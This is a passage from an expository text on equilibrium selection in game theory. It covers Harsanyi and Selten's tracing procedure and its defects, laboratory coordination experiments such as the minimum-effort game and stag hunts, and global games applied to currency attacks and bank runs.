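where sᵢ(a) is the probability he gives to action a, the sum is over all his actions, αᵢ adjusts for the size of his payoffs, and ε is a small positive number. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so every player keeps at least a little probability on every action. There is then exactly one equilibrium at t = 0. The procedure follows the path from there to t = 1 and finally lets ε go to zero. In both examples of a tie, it ends at the mixed equilibrium.

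Harsanyi claimed that this always worked, but his proof had a gap. As van Damme recounts, Schanuel, Simon and Zame pointed out in 1991 that the continuation of the path need not be a curve and that the final limit might not exist. They also repaired the construction by showing that, for all but a finite number of values of ε, there is a unique smooth curve to follow, and that the limit exists if one avoids the exceptions. The repaired construction gives the same result as linear tracing whenever linear tracing has a unique answer.

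### Defects

One problem is that risk dominance can be circular. Suppose two players each choose rock, paper or scissors. They get 3 each if they match. Otherwise the winner by the usual rules gets 2 and the loser gets 0. All three ways of matching are strict equilibria. A player who leaves the rock equilibrium for scissors loses 3, while one who leaves the scissors equilibrium for rock loses only 1, so rock risk-dominates scissors. By the same reasoning, scissors risk-dominates paper and paper risk-dominates rock. Risk dominance therefore can't single out one of the three equilibria, and the procedure has to replace them with their average. In the resulting solution, both players choose each action with equal probability and get 5/3 on average, although matching on any action would give them 3 each.

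Duplicating an action can also change the solution. Suppose one player can end the game, go left or go right, and the other must respond to left or right without seeing which was chosen. If the theory recommends ending the game, the second player moves only if the first makes a mistake. Listing "left" twice makes a mistaken move to the left twice as likely as one to the right, so the second player should prepare for left. Listing "right" twice instead has the opposite effect. Merging duplicates in step 3 doesn't prevent this, because step 1 has already assigned the mistake probabilities.

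The same perturbation can lead the theory to select a dominated strategy, as Van Damme showed with an example in 1990. This can happen because players must allow for their own future mistakes. A player may do best to stop early rather than risk a mistake later, even when continuing and then choosing correctly would never be worse than stopping.

Finally, a slight change in the game can make the solution jump. Van Damme and Güth applied the theory to a job market in which productive workers can use education to signal that they are productive. When unproductive workers are rare, there is only one primitive formation, and in its equilibrium nobody signals. Once the share of unproductive workers passes a certain level, a second primitive formation appears, containing an equilibrium in which productive workers do signal. This equilibrium risk-dominates the other, so the solution changes abruptly.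 Güth and Selten found similar jumps in the price of a work of art that might be a forgery, and admitted that they had no plausible intuitive explanation for them.

The jumps and the effect of duplicates depend on the order of the steps and on how the modeller lists the actions, neither of which seems to give a player a reason to act. That makes these problems more troubling than a few odd results in contrived games, which might be acceptable in a theory of rational play.

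### Revisions

Güth and Kalkofen proposed a theory in 1989 that avoids circular comparisons. It is based on a player's resistance to leaving an equilibrium, which is how probable a switch by the others to a rival equilibrium can become before he would switch too. In the running example, a hunter's resistance is 1/3 at the stag equilibrium and 2/3 at the hare equilibrium. The theory combines the players' resistances into one number for each pair of equilibria and selects the equilibrium that meets the least resistance from the other equilibria, comparing the strongest resistances first. It therefore selects hare over stag. But there are several ways to combine the players' resistances, and van Damme reports that the choice can change the solution.

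In 1995 Selten proposed axioms that allow only one rule for combining them, but they cover a limited class of games. In these games each player has two actions, there are two strict equilibria with no action in common, and the advantage of one action over the other depends linearly on the probabilities of the other players' actions. The rule agrees with ordinary risk dominance when there are two players, but not always when there are more.

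Harsanyi's own revision, *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (also 1995), goes further. It compares all the equilibria at once to find the least risky, which avoids the cycles that pairwise comparisons can produce. It also drops payoff dominance, the criterion by which the 1988 theory selected stag in the running game.

### Consistency rules out selection

Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996) showed in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* that no revision of this kind can meet three conditions on a solution concept. First, the concept must accept at least one combination of strategies in every game. Second, in a game with only one player, it must accept every choice that maximises that player's payoff. Third, it must be consistent, which means that if some players are bound to play their part of a solution, the others' parts are still a solution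 of the game that remains. Only Nash equilibrium itself meets all three conditions, so a theory that selects among equilibria has to violate one of them.

The proof embeds a game in a larger one that has only one equilibrium. For the stag hunt, the larger game could add a gamekeeper who decides, at the same time as the hunters choose, whether to close the forest to stag hunting. If he closes it, anyone who hunts stag gets nothing, and the payoff from hunting hare is unchanged. The gamekeeper gets 0 if he leaves the forest open, and the number of stag hunters minus 1/2 if he closes it. If both hunters hunt stag, he wants to close the forest, and then they would rather hunt hare. If both hunt hare, he wants to leave it open. Even with mixed strategies, the only equilibrium is that he leaves the forest open and both hunters hunt hare, so any theory that accepts some equilibrium of this game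 must accept this one.

If the gamekeeper must leave the forest open, the hunters are back in the original stag hunt, and consistency requires the theory to accept the hare equilibrium there too. With a different gamekeeper, who can fine hare hunters and wants to do so when there are enough of them, consistency would require the theory to accept the stag equilibrium. A consistent theory therefore has to accept both equilibria and cannot select one.

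It is not obvious that a good theory should be consistent in this sense. When the gamekeeper is free to act, the hunters have a reason to avoid stag because of what he would do if they hunted it. That reason disappears once he is bound. A supporter of equilibrium selection can therefore reply that the two situations differ in a relevant way, even though the gamekeeper leaves the forest open in both.

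### Other paths and the difficulty of following them

Later work has altered the path, often to make it easier for a computer to follow. When there are more than two players, linear tracing alone can miss the trembling-hand perfect equilibria. Cao and Dang (2022), in *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium*, address this by having players respond to a mixture of the others' strategies and a prior that gives every action some probability. A penalty term makes the path smooth, and the path always ends at a perfect equilibrium. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends both tracing procedures to games with many players and successive moves. It represents a strategy by a player's possible sequences of moves, which avoids listing a complete plan for every contingency.

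A change of path can also change which equilibrium the players reach. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study games in which players get something only if they all choose the same action. Their path starts with every action equally likely and has a logarithmic term that loses influence only as the real payoffs gain weight. With two players, it leads to the action with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs. Suppose matching on A gives one player 16 and the other 1, while matching on B gives each player 5. The square roots add up to 5 for A and about 4.5 for B, so this path leads to A. But B is risk-dominant, because its product of deviation losses is 25, compared with 16 for A. Harsanyi's linear procedure leads to B from the same starting point. The square-root rule does not hold with three players.

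Finding the end of the path can be extremely hard. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding the equilibrium that linear tracing selects, even approximately, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method exists for all such problems. The result holds even for two players and for priors of the kind Harsanyi and Selten prescribe.

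The problem is difficult partly because a correct answer is hard to recognise. Anyone can check whether a combination of strategies is an equilibrium by looking for a profitable deviation. But there is no known short way to check that it lies at the end of the path from a particular prior, and the path may be enormously long. Goldberg and colleagues also show that paths of this general kind can reverse direction exponentially many times, with t falling as well as rising.

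These are worst cases, and two hunters with two actions each can trace their path in their heads. But the theory was meant for every finite game, and Nash had required that players be able to deduce the prediction themselves. In large games, players may have no practical way to find the solution, even when a unique one exists.

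## What people do in coordination experiments

Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance on theoretical grounds, but experiments can show whether people follow it. Economists began testing games with better and worse equilibria in the laboratory around 1990. Typically, each student in a group sees the payoffs, chooses an action without talking to the others, and learns the result before the next round. The students earn cash according to their choices.

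### The minimum-effort game

The best-known of these experiments comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each member of a group chooses an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice limits what everyone gets, much as a report can't go out until its slowest author has finished. In dollars, a player's payoff for the round is

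0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10.

Each of the seven outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort level is a strict equilibrium. Suppose everyone chooses 4. A player who goes up to 5 alone pays 10 cents more for effort without raising the minimum. A player who goes down to 3 alone saves 10 cents but lowers the minimum by one, which costs him 20 cents. Either way he ends up 10 cents worse off, and the same calculation applies at the other levels. The equilibrium at 7 is payoff-dominant. With two players and only two effort levels, the game would be a stag hunt.

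The game has a potential, which is 0.20 times the lowest effort minus 0.10 times the sum of all the efforts. If n players all choose effort e, the potential is

0.20e − 0.10ne = 0.10(2 − n)e.

With three or more players, the potential is highest when everyone chooses 1. With two players, it is zero at every uniform effort level, so maximising it does not single out one equilibrium. If effort is free, the second term disappears and the potential is highest when everyone chooses 7, whatever the group size.

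Large groups behaved much as the potential predicts. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that van Huyck and colleagues ran seven sessions with groups of 14 to 16, and that the minimum was 1 in all of them after the third round. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) reports that more than three-quarters of the participants were choosing 1 by the last round. When effort was free, 96% chose 7 in the last round. This is weaker evidence for the potential, because with free effort a player earns at least as much by choosing 7 as by choosing a lower number, whatever the others do.

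Van Huyck and colleagues also ran the costly game with pairs. When the same two people played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7. When partners changed at random, choices varied widely. The potential is the same at every effort level that both players share, so it can't explain why most fixed pairs reached 7.

One possible explanation is that a fixed partner makes it worthwhile to set an example. Choosing 7 against a partner who chooses 1 costs 60 cents more than choosing 1. But if the partner then moves up to 7, each player earns 60 cents more in every later round. With a new partner each round, most of that benefit would go to other people.

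Weber collected results from several studies of the seven-level game. The table shows how often the fifth-round minimum was at the best and worst levels.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters because one cautious player is enough to bring the minimum down. Suppose a player is choosing between one effort level and the next one up, and all the others will choose one of these two. The higher effort gains him 10 cents if everyone else also chooses it and loses him 10 cents otherwise, so it raises his expected earnings only if the probability that they all choose it is above 1/2. If the others choose independently, he needs to be more than 50% confident in a single partner, more than 71% confident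 in each of two, and more than about 95% confident in each of thirteen.

Harsanyi and Selten's version of risk dominance for larger groups also predicts this effect. In the same two-level choice, their constructed prior assigns each of the other players a 1/2 probability of choosing the higher effort. In a group of three, the probability that both others do so is 1/4, so everyone starts with the lower effort and stays there. Güth's rule, which compares products of deviation losses, gives a tie in this choice for any group size, because every deviation costs 10 cents. The difference between pairs and larger groups is therefore evidence against Güth's rule, at least as a prediction of behaviour.

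Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to strategic uncertainty, a player's doubt about what the others will do. The usual refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain it, because all seven equilibria are strict. Weber describes a model, adapted from later work by Crawford, in which each player moves part of the way from their own previous choice towards the previous round's minimum, with a random error that tends to shrink with experience. The lowest error is likely to be lower in a larger group. This lowers the minimum, and the other players adjust towards it in the next round.

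### Changing the cost of effort

The experiments of van Huyck and colleagues compared free effort with effort that was very costly for groups of that size. Goeree and Holt tested less extreme cases. In their game, each player receives the lowest effort in the group minus c times his own effort, where c is the cost of a unit of effort. If n players all choose e, the potential is

e − nce = (1 − nc)e.

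In a minimum-effort game with n players, let c be the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value of a unit of the minimum. The game's potential is highest at the top effort level when nc is below 1 and at the bottom level when nc is above 1. In van Huyck and colleagues' game, c was one half and there were at least 14 players, so nc was 7 or more.

For any cost c between 0 and 1, a player who knows the others' efforts should match the lowest of them. Theories in which people imitate one another, or respond optimally to the previous round's efforts, therefore predict that changing the cost will make no difference. The potential does depend on the cost, because it reflects how much players lose by deviating.

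In the main experiment, ten students in each session played ten rounds in randomly changing pairs. They could choose any effort from 110 to 170, including fractions, and received their payoffs in cents. Three sessions had a cost of 1/4 and three a cost of 3/4.

First-round choices were spread across the whole range and did not differ significantly between the two costs. By the fifth round, choices in the low-cost sessions were clearly higher than those in the high-cost sessions. In the last three rounds, every low-cost choice was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every high-cost choice was below it. The averages were 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, compared with the 170 and 110 predicted by the potential, which therefore gave the right direction of movement but not the final levels. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, efforts stopped moving towards the predicted levels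 after six or seven rounds, which suggests that more practice would not have closed the gap.

To explain the gap, Goeree and Holt used the logit equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. The probability of an effort e is proportional to exp(πᵉ(e)/μ), where πᵉ(e) is its expected payoff and μ measures noise. When μ is large, choices are almost random. As μ approaches zero in this game, they approach the equilibrium that maximises the potential.

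Suppose F(e) is the probability that another player chooses an effort below e. In a pair, a player who raises his effort slightly above e raises the minimum only if his partner is higher still, so the gain per unit of effort is

1 − F(e) − c.

With three players, both of the others must be higher, and the gain is

(1 − F(e))² − c.

If c is 1/2 and each of the other players is equally likely to be above or below e, the gain is zero in a pair and −1/4 in a group of three. This helps explain why coordination at that cost is so much worse with three players than with two.

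From the last three rounds of the two-player sessions, Goeree and Holt estimated μ at 7.4, which gives average efforts of 154 and 126. The observed averages were close, at 159 and 126, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because μ was estimated from the same data. Applying the estimate to other games is a better test. For groups of three, the model predicted an average effort of 154 at a cost of 1/10 and 129 at a cost of 1/2. In the high-cost session, efforts fell nearly to the predicted level. In the low-cost session, they rose above it and stayed at the upper limit from about the seventh round. There was only one session at each cost, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

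The model also does not explain differences between groups playing the same game. The final averages in the three high-cost sessions with pairs were 131, 112 and 135. In the session that ended at 112, choices in the first three rounds had been more extreme than in the other two. Goeree and Holt suggest that players there became more pessimistic about their partners. An equilibrium model gives one prediction for all three sessions, so it cannot account for the effect of such early choices.

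### Which criterion predicts play in stag hunts?

The first experiment on the two-player stag hunt, by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1992, seemed to support risk dominance. A player should hunt stag only if he was more than 80% confident that his partner would too, and without communication the overwhelming majority of choices were hare. Schmidt and colleagues later found that players chose stag more often than not, and thought this supported Harsanyi and Selten's original preference for payoff dominance.

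*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reanalyses the data from these two studies and six others, with 970 subjects in all. It also reports a new experiment in which subjects played sixteen different stag hunts at once in each of fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. Stag was risk-dominant in eight of the games and hare in the other eight.

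The table gives the share of choices that match each criterion. For the earlier experiments, it leaves out 90 subjects whose games had a switching threshold of exactly 1/2, because neither equilibrium is risk-dominant at that threshold.

| | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier experiments, round 1** | 67% | 43% |
| **Earlier experiments, round 8** | 52% | 59% |
| **Sixteen games at once, round 1** | 61% | 63% |
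| **Sixteen games at once, round 15** | 51% | 79% |

As subjects gain experience, payoff dominance predicts their choices less well and risk dominance predicts them better. But the two sets of data differ greatly. In most of the earlier experiments hare was risk-dominant, and about 46% of the subjects in those games were still choosing stag in the eighth round. By then, everyone was choosing stag in some sessions and no one was in others. In the two earlier games where stag was risk-dominant, more than 90% of subjects chose it from the start.

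Dal Bó and colleagues found that the size of stag's basin of attraction predicts play better than whether stag is risk-dominant. They measure this size as 1 minus the switching threshold, so in the running stag hunt example it is 1/3, the same as a hunter's resistance to leaving the stag equilibrium. In both data sets, people chose stag more often when its basin was larger, and this relation strengthened with experience. In the new experiment, basin size had little effect when hare was risk-dominant and a large effect when stag was.

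Four of the sixteen games show how much the threshold can predict. In all four, each player gets 90 points if both hunt stag and 60 if both hunt hare.

| Switching threshold | Loss from leaving stag alone | Loss from leaving hare alone | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 25 | 50 | 44% | 10% |
| 0.47 | 45 | 40 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.24 | 65 | 20 | 84% | 97% |

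The game with a threshold of 0.67 has the same best replies as the running stag hunt example, and almost everyone ended up choosing hare. The first game's threshold is even less favourable to stag, yet half the subjects still chose stag in the last round. This is likely because mistakes in that game reduce payoffs only slightly, so the players had little reason to change what they were doing.

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John van Huyck examined this possibility in 2001 with three games that all had a threshold of 0.8. Dal Bó and colleagues express the deviation losses as multiples of what each player gains when both move from hare to stag. In one game the losses were 2 and 8 times that gain, and the share of stag fell from 53% in the first round to 31% in the eighth. In another they were 0.2 and 0.8 times the gain, and the share fell from 70% to 55%. People moved towards hare faster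 when the losses were larger relative to the gain. The multiples also rise when the gain itself is smaller, so a weaker attraction to stag could explain some of the difference.

Features outside the payoff table also affect what people choose. Among the earlier games with a threshold of 0.8, stag was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often. Similarly, fixed pairs did well in the minimum-effort game.

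Dal Bó and colleagues also tested two of the sixteen games separately, each with new subjects who played only that game. In both, stag was considerably more common than among subjects who played all sixteen. In one of the two, where hare was risk-dominant, the share of stag choices had fallen from 47% to 20% among subjects who played all sixteen games. Among those who played only that game, the share started higher and rose with experience. To test whether the mental effort of handling many games explained the difference, the researchers gave other subjects a single game with five actions instead of two. Play hardly changed, so that kind of complexity does not seem to be the explanation.

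These differences are hard to explain with any theory whose solution, like Harsanyi and Selten's, depends only on the game's mathematical structure. Two groups can face the same payoffs and settle on different equilibria because of what else they are doing that day. In one of the sixteen games, where stag was risk-dominant, stag play reached more than 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

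Dal Bó and colleagues found little sign that people choose hare out of an ordinary dislike of risk. In some sessions, a subject's points in one randomly chosen game became his percentage chance of winning $35. A subject who wants the best chance of the prize should then maximise expected points, however much he dislikes risk. Compared with sessions in which points converted directly into money, choices differed significantly in only three of the sixteen games in the first round, and in none by the last.

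In some games, people depart from both criteria. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of the subjects chose the corresponding action. It proposes a modified form of risk dominance to explain this. The result suggests that conflict between the two criteria is not the only reason people fail to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

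### Moving a group to the better equilibrium

Early play can have lasting effects. In 1991, Van Huyck and colleagues studied a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Goeree and Holt report that the median stayed at its first-round level in all twelve sessions. One person's low choice usually can't move a median, so there is less pressure on the group to drift downwards than when the minimum counts. But the payoffs also penalised players by the square of their distance from the median, which may have made them more reluctant to depart from it.

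If groups tend to stay where they start, an intervention may need to work only briefly. The simplest is to let players talk beforehand. Weber notes that Charness found communication helps small groups, despite Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt stag carries no information. Large groups still have difficulty coordinating even when they can communicate, perhaps because the minimum-effort game requires more confidence in each player as the group grows. In a pair, a player needs to be 50% confident that the other will choose the higher effort, so a promise that makes this 80% likely is enough. It is not enough in a group of fourteen, where the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of the others.

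Changing incentives can also help. Weber cites two studies in which this improved coordination in groups of seven or eight. In one of them, the groups competed with each other. He suggests that managers could temporarily change the payoffs to make the better equilibrium easier to reach, and refers to an experiment by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper on overcoming coordination failure in organisations.

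The potential shows how a temporary bonus could have a permanent effect. Suppose four people play the original minimum-effort game, so the potential at a uniform effort e is −0.20e and is highest at 1. A manager now raises the reward for each unit of the minimum from 20 cents to 50. The potential becomes 0.50e − 0.40e, or 0.10e, and is highest at 7. If the group moves to 7 and the manager then withdraws the bonus, 7 is still a strict equilibrium. But the potential is again highest at 1, so whether the group stays at 7 depends on its members continuing to trust one another.

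In his own experiment, Weber tested a different approach, starting with a pair and letting the group grow. He used the seven-level game with every payoff 40 cents lower than in the original. In five control sessions, groups of twelve played from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 in all of them. In the growth sessions, two people played for several rounds before others joined, nearly always one at a time, until all twelve were playing. Everyone knew the schedule in advance. The sessions lasted 22 rounds.

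In nine of the growth sessions, the newcomers saw the minimum from every earlier round, and everyone knew that they had seen it. In eight of these sessions, the original pair reached 7 and stayed there for at least two rounds before anyone joined, and in the ninth the pair settled on 6. When the groups first reached twelve members, their minimums were 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. No control group ever had a minimum above 4.

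In three other sessions, the newcomers waited in a separate room and didn't learn the earlier results. The original pairs did about as well as before, but the minimum fell below 7 by the time the group had four members and reached 1 by the time it had eight. In each session, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 when they first played. Shared knowledge of past success therefore seems to have mattered, in addition to slow growth. A newcomer who has seen a run of 7s can expect the others to choose 7 again, and they have reason to expect the same of him.

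The evidence is encouraging but limited. Choices within a session influence one another, so the safest comparison treats each session as a single observation. Tested this way, the difference between the informed growth sessions and the controls has a one-sided p-value of about 0.1, and the difference between growth with and without information has one of 0.07. Growth also failed in a third of the informed sessions. In one of these, the players seem to have learned that the minimum fell by one whenever somebody joined, and several began to lower their choices in anticipation.

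In a further experiment, Weber had participants act as managers and decide how quickly to add people. All four managers went too fast at first, and the minimum dropped. Two then restarted with small groups and grew them more slowly, reaching minimums of 6 and 7 in groups of twelve.

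## How noisy private information can leave one equilibrium

The subjects in these experiments saw the exact payoffs. Hunters in a forest would have to estimate the number of hares, and their estimates would differ slightly. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that such differences, however small, can reduce the equilibria of the stag hunt to one. In their model, called a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Each player's beliefs about the others follow from what he has observed, whereas Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure starts from an assumed prior about what the players will do.

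### From dominant actions to a single cut-off

Let x be the payoff each hunter gets when both hunt hare. A hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets x + 1, and the other payoffs are unchanged.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **Hunt hare** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

The running game has x = 2. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected advantage of stag over hare is 4p − (p + x), or 3p − x. If x is below 0, stag is better whatever the partner does, and if x is above 3, hare is better. Between these values, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria.

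Van Damme works through the case in which x could be anything from −1 to 4, with all values equally likely. Each hunter observes x plus an error of his own. Suppose the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. Unless he is very close to the ends of the range, a hunter's best estimate of x is the figure he observes, and his partner's figure is as likely to be higher as lower. The hunters can then reason as follows:

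1. A hunter who observes more than 3 hunts hare, because he expects hare to pay more whatever his partner does.
2. A hunter who observes exactly 3 knows that his partner has observed more than 3 with probability 1/2, and will then hunt hare. The probability that the partner hunts stag is therefore at most 1/2, and the advantage of stag is at most 3/2 − 3, or −3/2. Hare is better by a wide margin, so it is also better for somewhat lower observations, down to about 2.86.
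3. Both hunters can work this out, so each knows that the other hunts hare after observing more than 2.86. The same argument lowers the boundary to about 2.74, then to 2.64, and so on.

At any boundary k, the partner hunts stag with probability at most 1/2, so the advantage of stag is at most 3/2 − k. The boundary falls until this upper bound reaches zero, at k = 3/2.

The same reasoning also works starting from low observations. A hunter who observes less than 0 hunts stag. One who observes exactly 0 therefore expects his partner to hunt stag with probability at least 1/2, so he hunts stag too. Repeating this argument raises the boundary below which hunters choose stag from 0 to 3/2. Each hunter therefore hunts stag if he observes less than 3/2 and hare if he observes more.

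In the running game, both hunters observe something between 1.9 and 2.1, so both hunt hare. At every x, risk dominance selects the same equilibrium as noisy information does, because the switching threshold is x/3, which is above 1/2 exactly when x is above 3/2. Carlsson and van Damme proved that the two methods agree in two-player, two-action games in general. Under fairly weak conditions, neither the distribution of the errors nor the players' initial beliefs about x affect the result as the errors shrink.

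The outcome is often worse than it could be. When x is between 3/2 and 3, each hunter would get 4 if both hunted stag, and this would be an equilibrium if they knew x exactly. *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) attributes this kind of loss to the players choosing separately.

The hunters might try to avoid the loss by telling each other what they have observed. Morris and Shin (2000) say in *Global Games* that the success of this depends on whether a player who takes the safe action gains when the other takes the risky one. A hare hunter gains 1 if his partner hunts stag, so he has a reason to claim that hares are scarce, and the hunters can't rely on honest reports. If he preferred his partner to hunt hare too, honesty could be an equilibrium, and the hunters could reach the better outcome. Aumann's objection to promises depends on the same feature of the payoffs.

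### Why a tiny error has a large effect

Small errors in the hunters' observations can eliminate the stag equilibrium, even though a strict equilibrium survives any small enough change in known payoffs. This is because each hunter also uses his own observation to infer what his partner has probably observed.

Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with disturbances that affect each hunter separately. Suppose x is known to be 2, but each hunter has an independent 1% chance of finding a hare so fine that he will take it whatever his partner does. If the plan is to hunt stag, a hunter who finds no such hare can still be 99% confident that his partner will do so. He needs to be only 2/3 confident, so the stag equilibrium survives. In a global game, a hunter at any boundary between hunting stag and hunting hare sees only a 50% chance that his partner will hunt stag.

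The hunters also lack common knowledge of the payoffs. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With errors of up to 0.1, a hunter who observes 2 knows that hare is not dominant, because x is at most 2.1. But his partner may have observed 2.2, and would then think that the first hunter might have observed 2.4. After five such steps, the possible observation reaches 3, where hare becomes dominant. With errors of up to 0.001, reaching 3 takes 500 steps.

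A remote possibility at the end of a long chain would not matter if the hunters were confident enough at each step. Morris and Shin use an idea from Dov Monderer and Dov Samet to explain how much confidence they need. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When initial beliefs about x are flat, it is never common p-belief that x lies below a given number, for any p above 1/2. Stag is a best reply only for a hunter who is at least 2/3 confident that his partner will hunt stag, while hare requires only 1/3 confidence that his partner will hunt hare.

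The hunters can come close to common knowledge that stag is an equilibrium and still hunt hare. For any finite number of layers of belief and any level of confidence short of certainty, if the errors are small enough, the hunters can be that confident, through that many layers, that x is close to 2 and that stag is therefore an equilibrium.

The argument works only if the hunters consider it possible, even if unlikely, that x is extreme enough to make an action dominant. If both hunters know that x is between 0.5 and 2.5, neither action is ever dominant, and always hunting stag and always hunting hare are both equilibria.

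The argument also requires many steps of reasoning. With errors of up to 0.1, it takes 15 rounds of elimination to establish that a hunter who observes 2 should hunt hare. With errors of up to 0.01, it takes well over a hundred. Van Damme and Carlsson concede that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality. His hunters gave no thought to the next day and would abandon the stag for any hare within reach.

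Morris and Shin reply that a much simpler rule leads to the same choices. A hunter can estimate x, assume that his partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and choose the best response. This makes the prediction more plausible but the theory harder to test. People might use such a rule because they have no idea what their partner will do, so finding that they follow it would not show that they had eliminated dominated choices.

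### What the marginal player believes in a large group

In a group, a player must consider how many others will cooperate. Suppose everyone cooperates after observing a value below some cut-off, and one player has observed exactly the cut-off. The others who cooperate are those who observed lower values, so their number depends on how his error ranks among all n players' errors. If the errors come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, so he assigns probability 1/n to each possible number of other cooperators, from 0 to n − 1.

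In a very large group, the player considers every share of cooperators from 0 to 1 equally likely. Oyama (2023) gives a short derivation in *Global Games I*. Let F(e) be the probability that an error is below e. If the player's own error is e, a share F(e) of the others have lower errors and observe lower values than he does. He doesn't know e, but his error has a probability of 0.3 of being among the lowest 30%, so F(e) has a probability of 0.3 of being below 0.3. The same holds for every other share, so F(e) is uniformly distributed.

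This belief determines the cut-off. Let d(s, x) be the advantage of cooperating when a share s of the others cooperate. The cut-off x\* is the value at which the average advantage over all shares is zero:

∫₀¹ d(s, x\*) ds = 0.

In a large-group stag hunt with an advantage of 3s − x, the average is 3/2 − x, so the cut-off is again 3/2.

The uniform belief is correct only at the cut-off. A player who observes much less than 3/2 can be almost certain that nearly everyone else will cooperate. He would still make the right choice if he acted on the uniform belief, because the advantage of cooperating always rises as x falls.

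### A currency attack with numbers

Morris and Shin applied this reasoning to currency crises in 1998. Suppose a government holds its currency at a value of 1, and speculators can attack it by betting that it will fall. If the government gives up, the currency drops to 0.60 and each speculator who attacked gains 0.40. Attacking costs 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. The government gives up if the share of speculators attacking is at least θ, which measures the strength of the economy.

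If everyone knows θ and it is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. In one, all the speculators attack, the currency falls, and each makes 0.30. In the other, none attack, the currency holds, and a speculator who attacked alone would lose 0.10.

Now suppose each speculator observes θ with a small error. A speculator at the cut-off θ\* considers every share of attackers equally likely, so he gives the attack a probability of 1 − θ\* of succeeding. He is indifferent between attacking and staying out if

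0.40 × (1 − θ\*) = 0.10,

which gives θ\* = 0.75. When the errors are very small, the currency falls if an attack needs less than three-quarters of the speculators, and otherwise it holds. Doubling the cost of attacking to 0.20 would lower the cut-off to 0.50.

In Morris and Shin's own model, the size of the fall can also depend on the state of the economy. Their 1998 paper stated the condition for the cut-off incorrectly, and they corrected it after Heinemann pointed out the mistake.

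Suppose the government now arranges a line of credit that raises the share needed for a successful attack from θ to θ + 0.10. The cut-off falls to 0.65. When θ is between 0.65 and 0.75, the credit saves the currency, even though an attack by all the speculators would still succeed. It works by making each speculator less confident that enough others will attack.

*Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (Morris and Shin, 2001) applies the same logic to a simple model of a bank run. Depositors who do not need their money yet can leave it in the bank or withdraw it. Leaving it has a payoff of r − w, where r depends on the return on the bank's investments and w is the share of these depositors who withdraw. Withdrawing has a payoff of 0. A depositor at the cut-off expects w to be 1/2 on average, so when the errors in private information are very small, there is a run whenever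 r is below 1/2. If r is 0.4, everyone withdraws, though each would get 0.4 if they all stayed.

A 10% penalty on withdrawals would prevent this run. In the model, the penalty reduces the payoff from withdrawing to the natural logarithm of 0.9, or about −0.105, which lowers the cut-off to 0.395. If the depositors knew r exactly, both equilibria would still exist with the penalty, and we could not tell from the theory whether it had helped.

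Better collateral can make a loan worth less. Morris and Shin consider lenders to a project who can either renew their loans or take the collateral. The project fails if too many of them pull out. More valuable collateral protects a lender when the project fails, but it also makes pulling out more attractive, so failure becomes more likely. In one of their examples, a loan that would pay 1 if the project succeeded is worth about 0.50 when the collateral is almost worthless, but only about 0.22 when the collateral is worth 0.20.

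These models also affect how to interpret evidence about crises. Morris and Shin point out that people have most reason to fear one another's withdrawal when the economy is weak. Crises should therefore mostly strike weak economies even if self-fulfilling fears are important, so this pattern does not show that such fears play little part.

### When the hunt needs everyone

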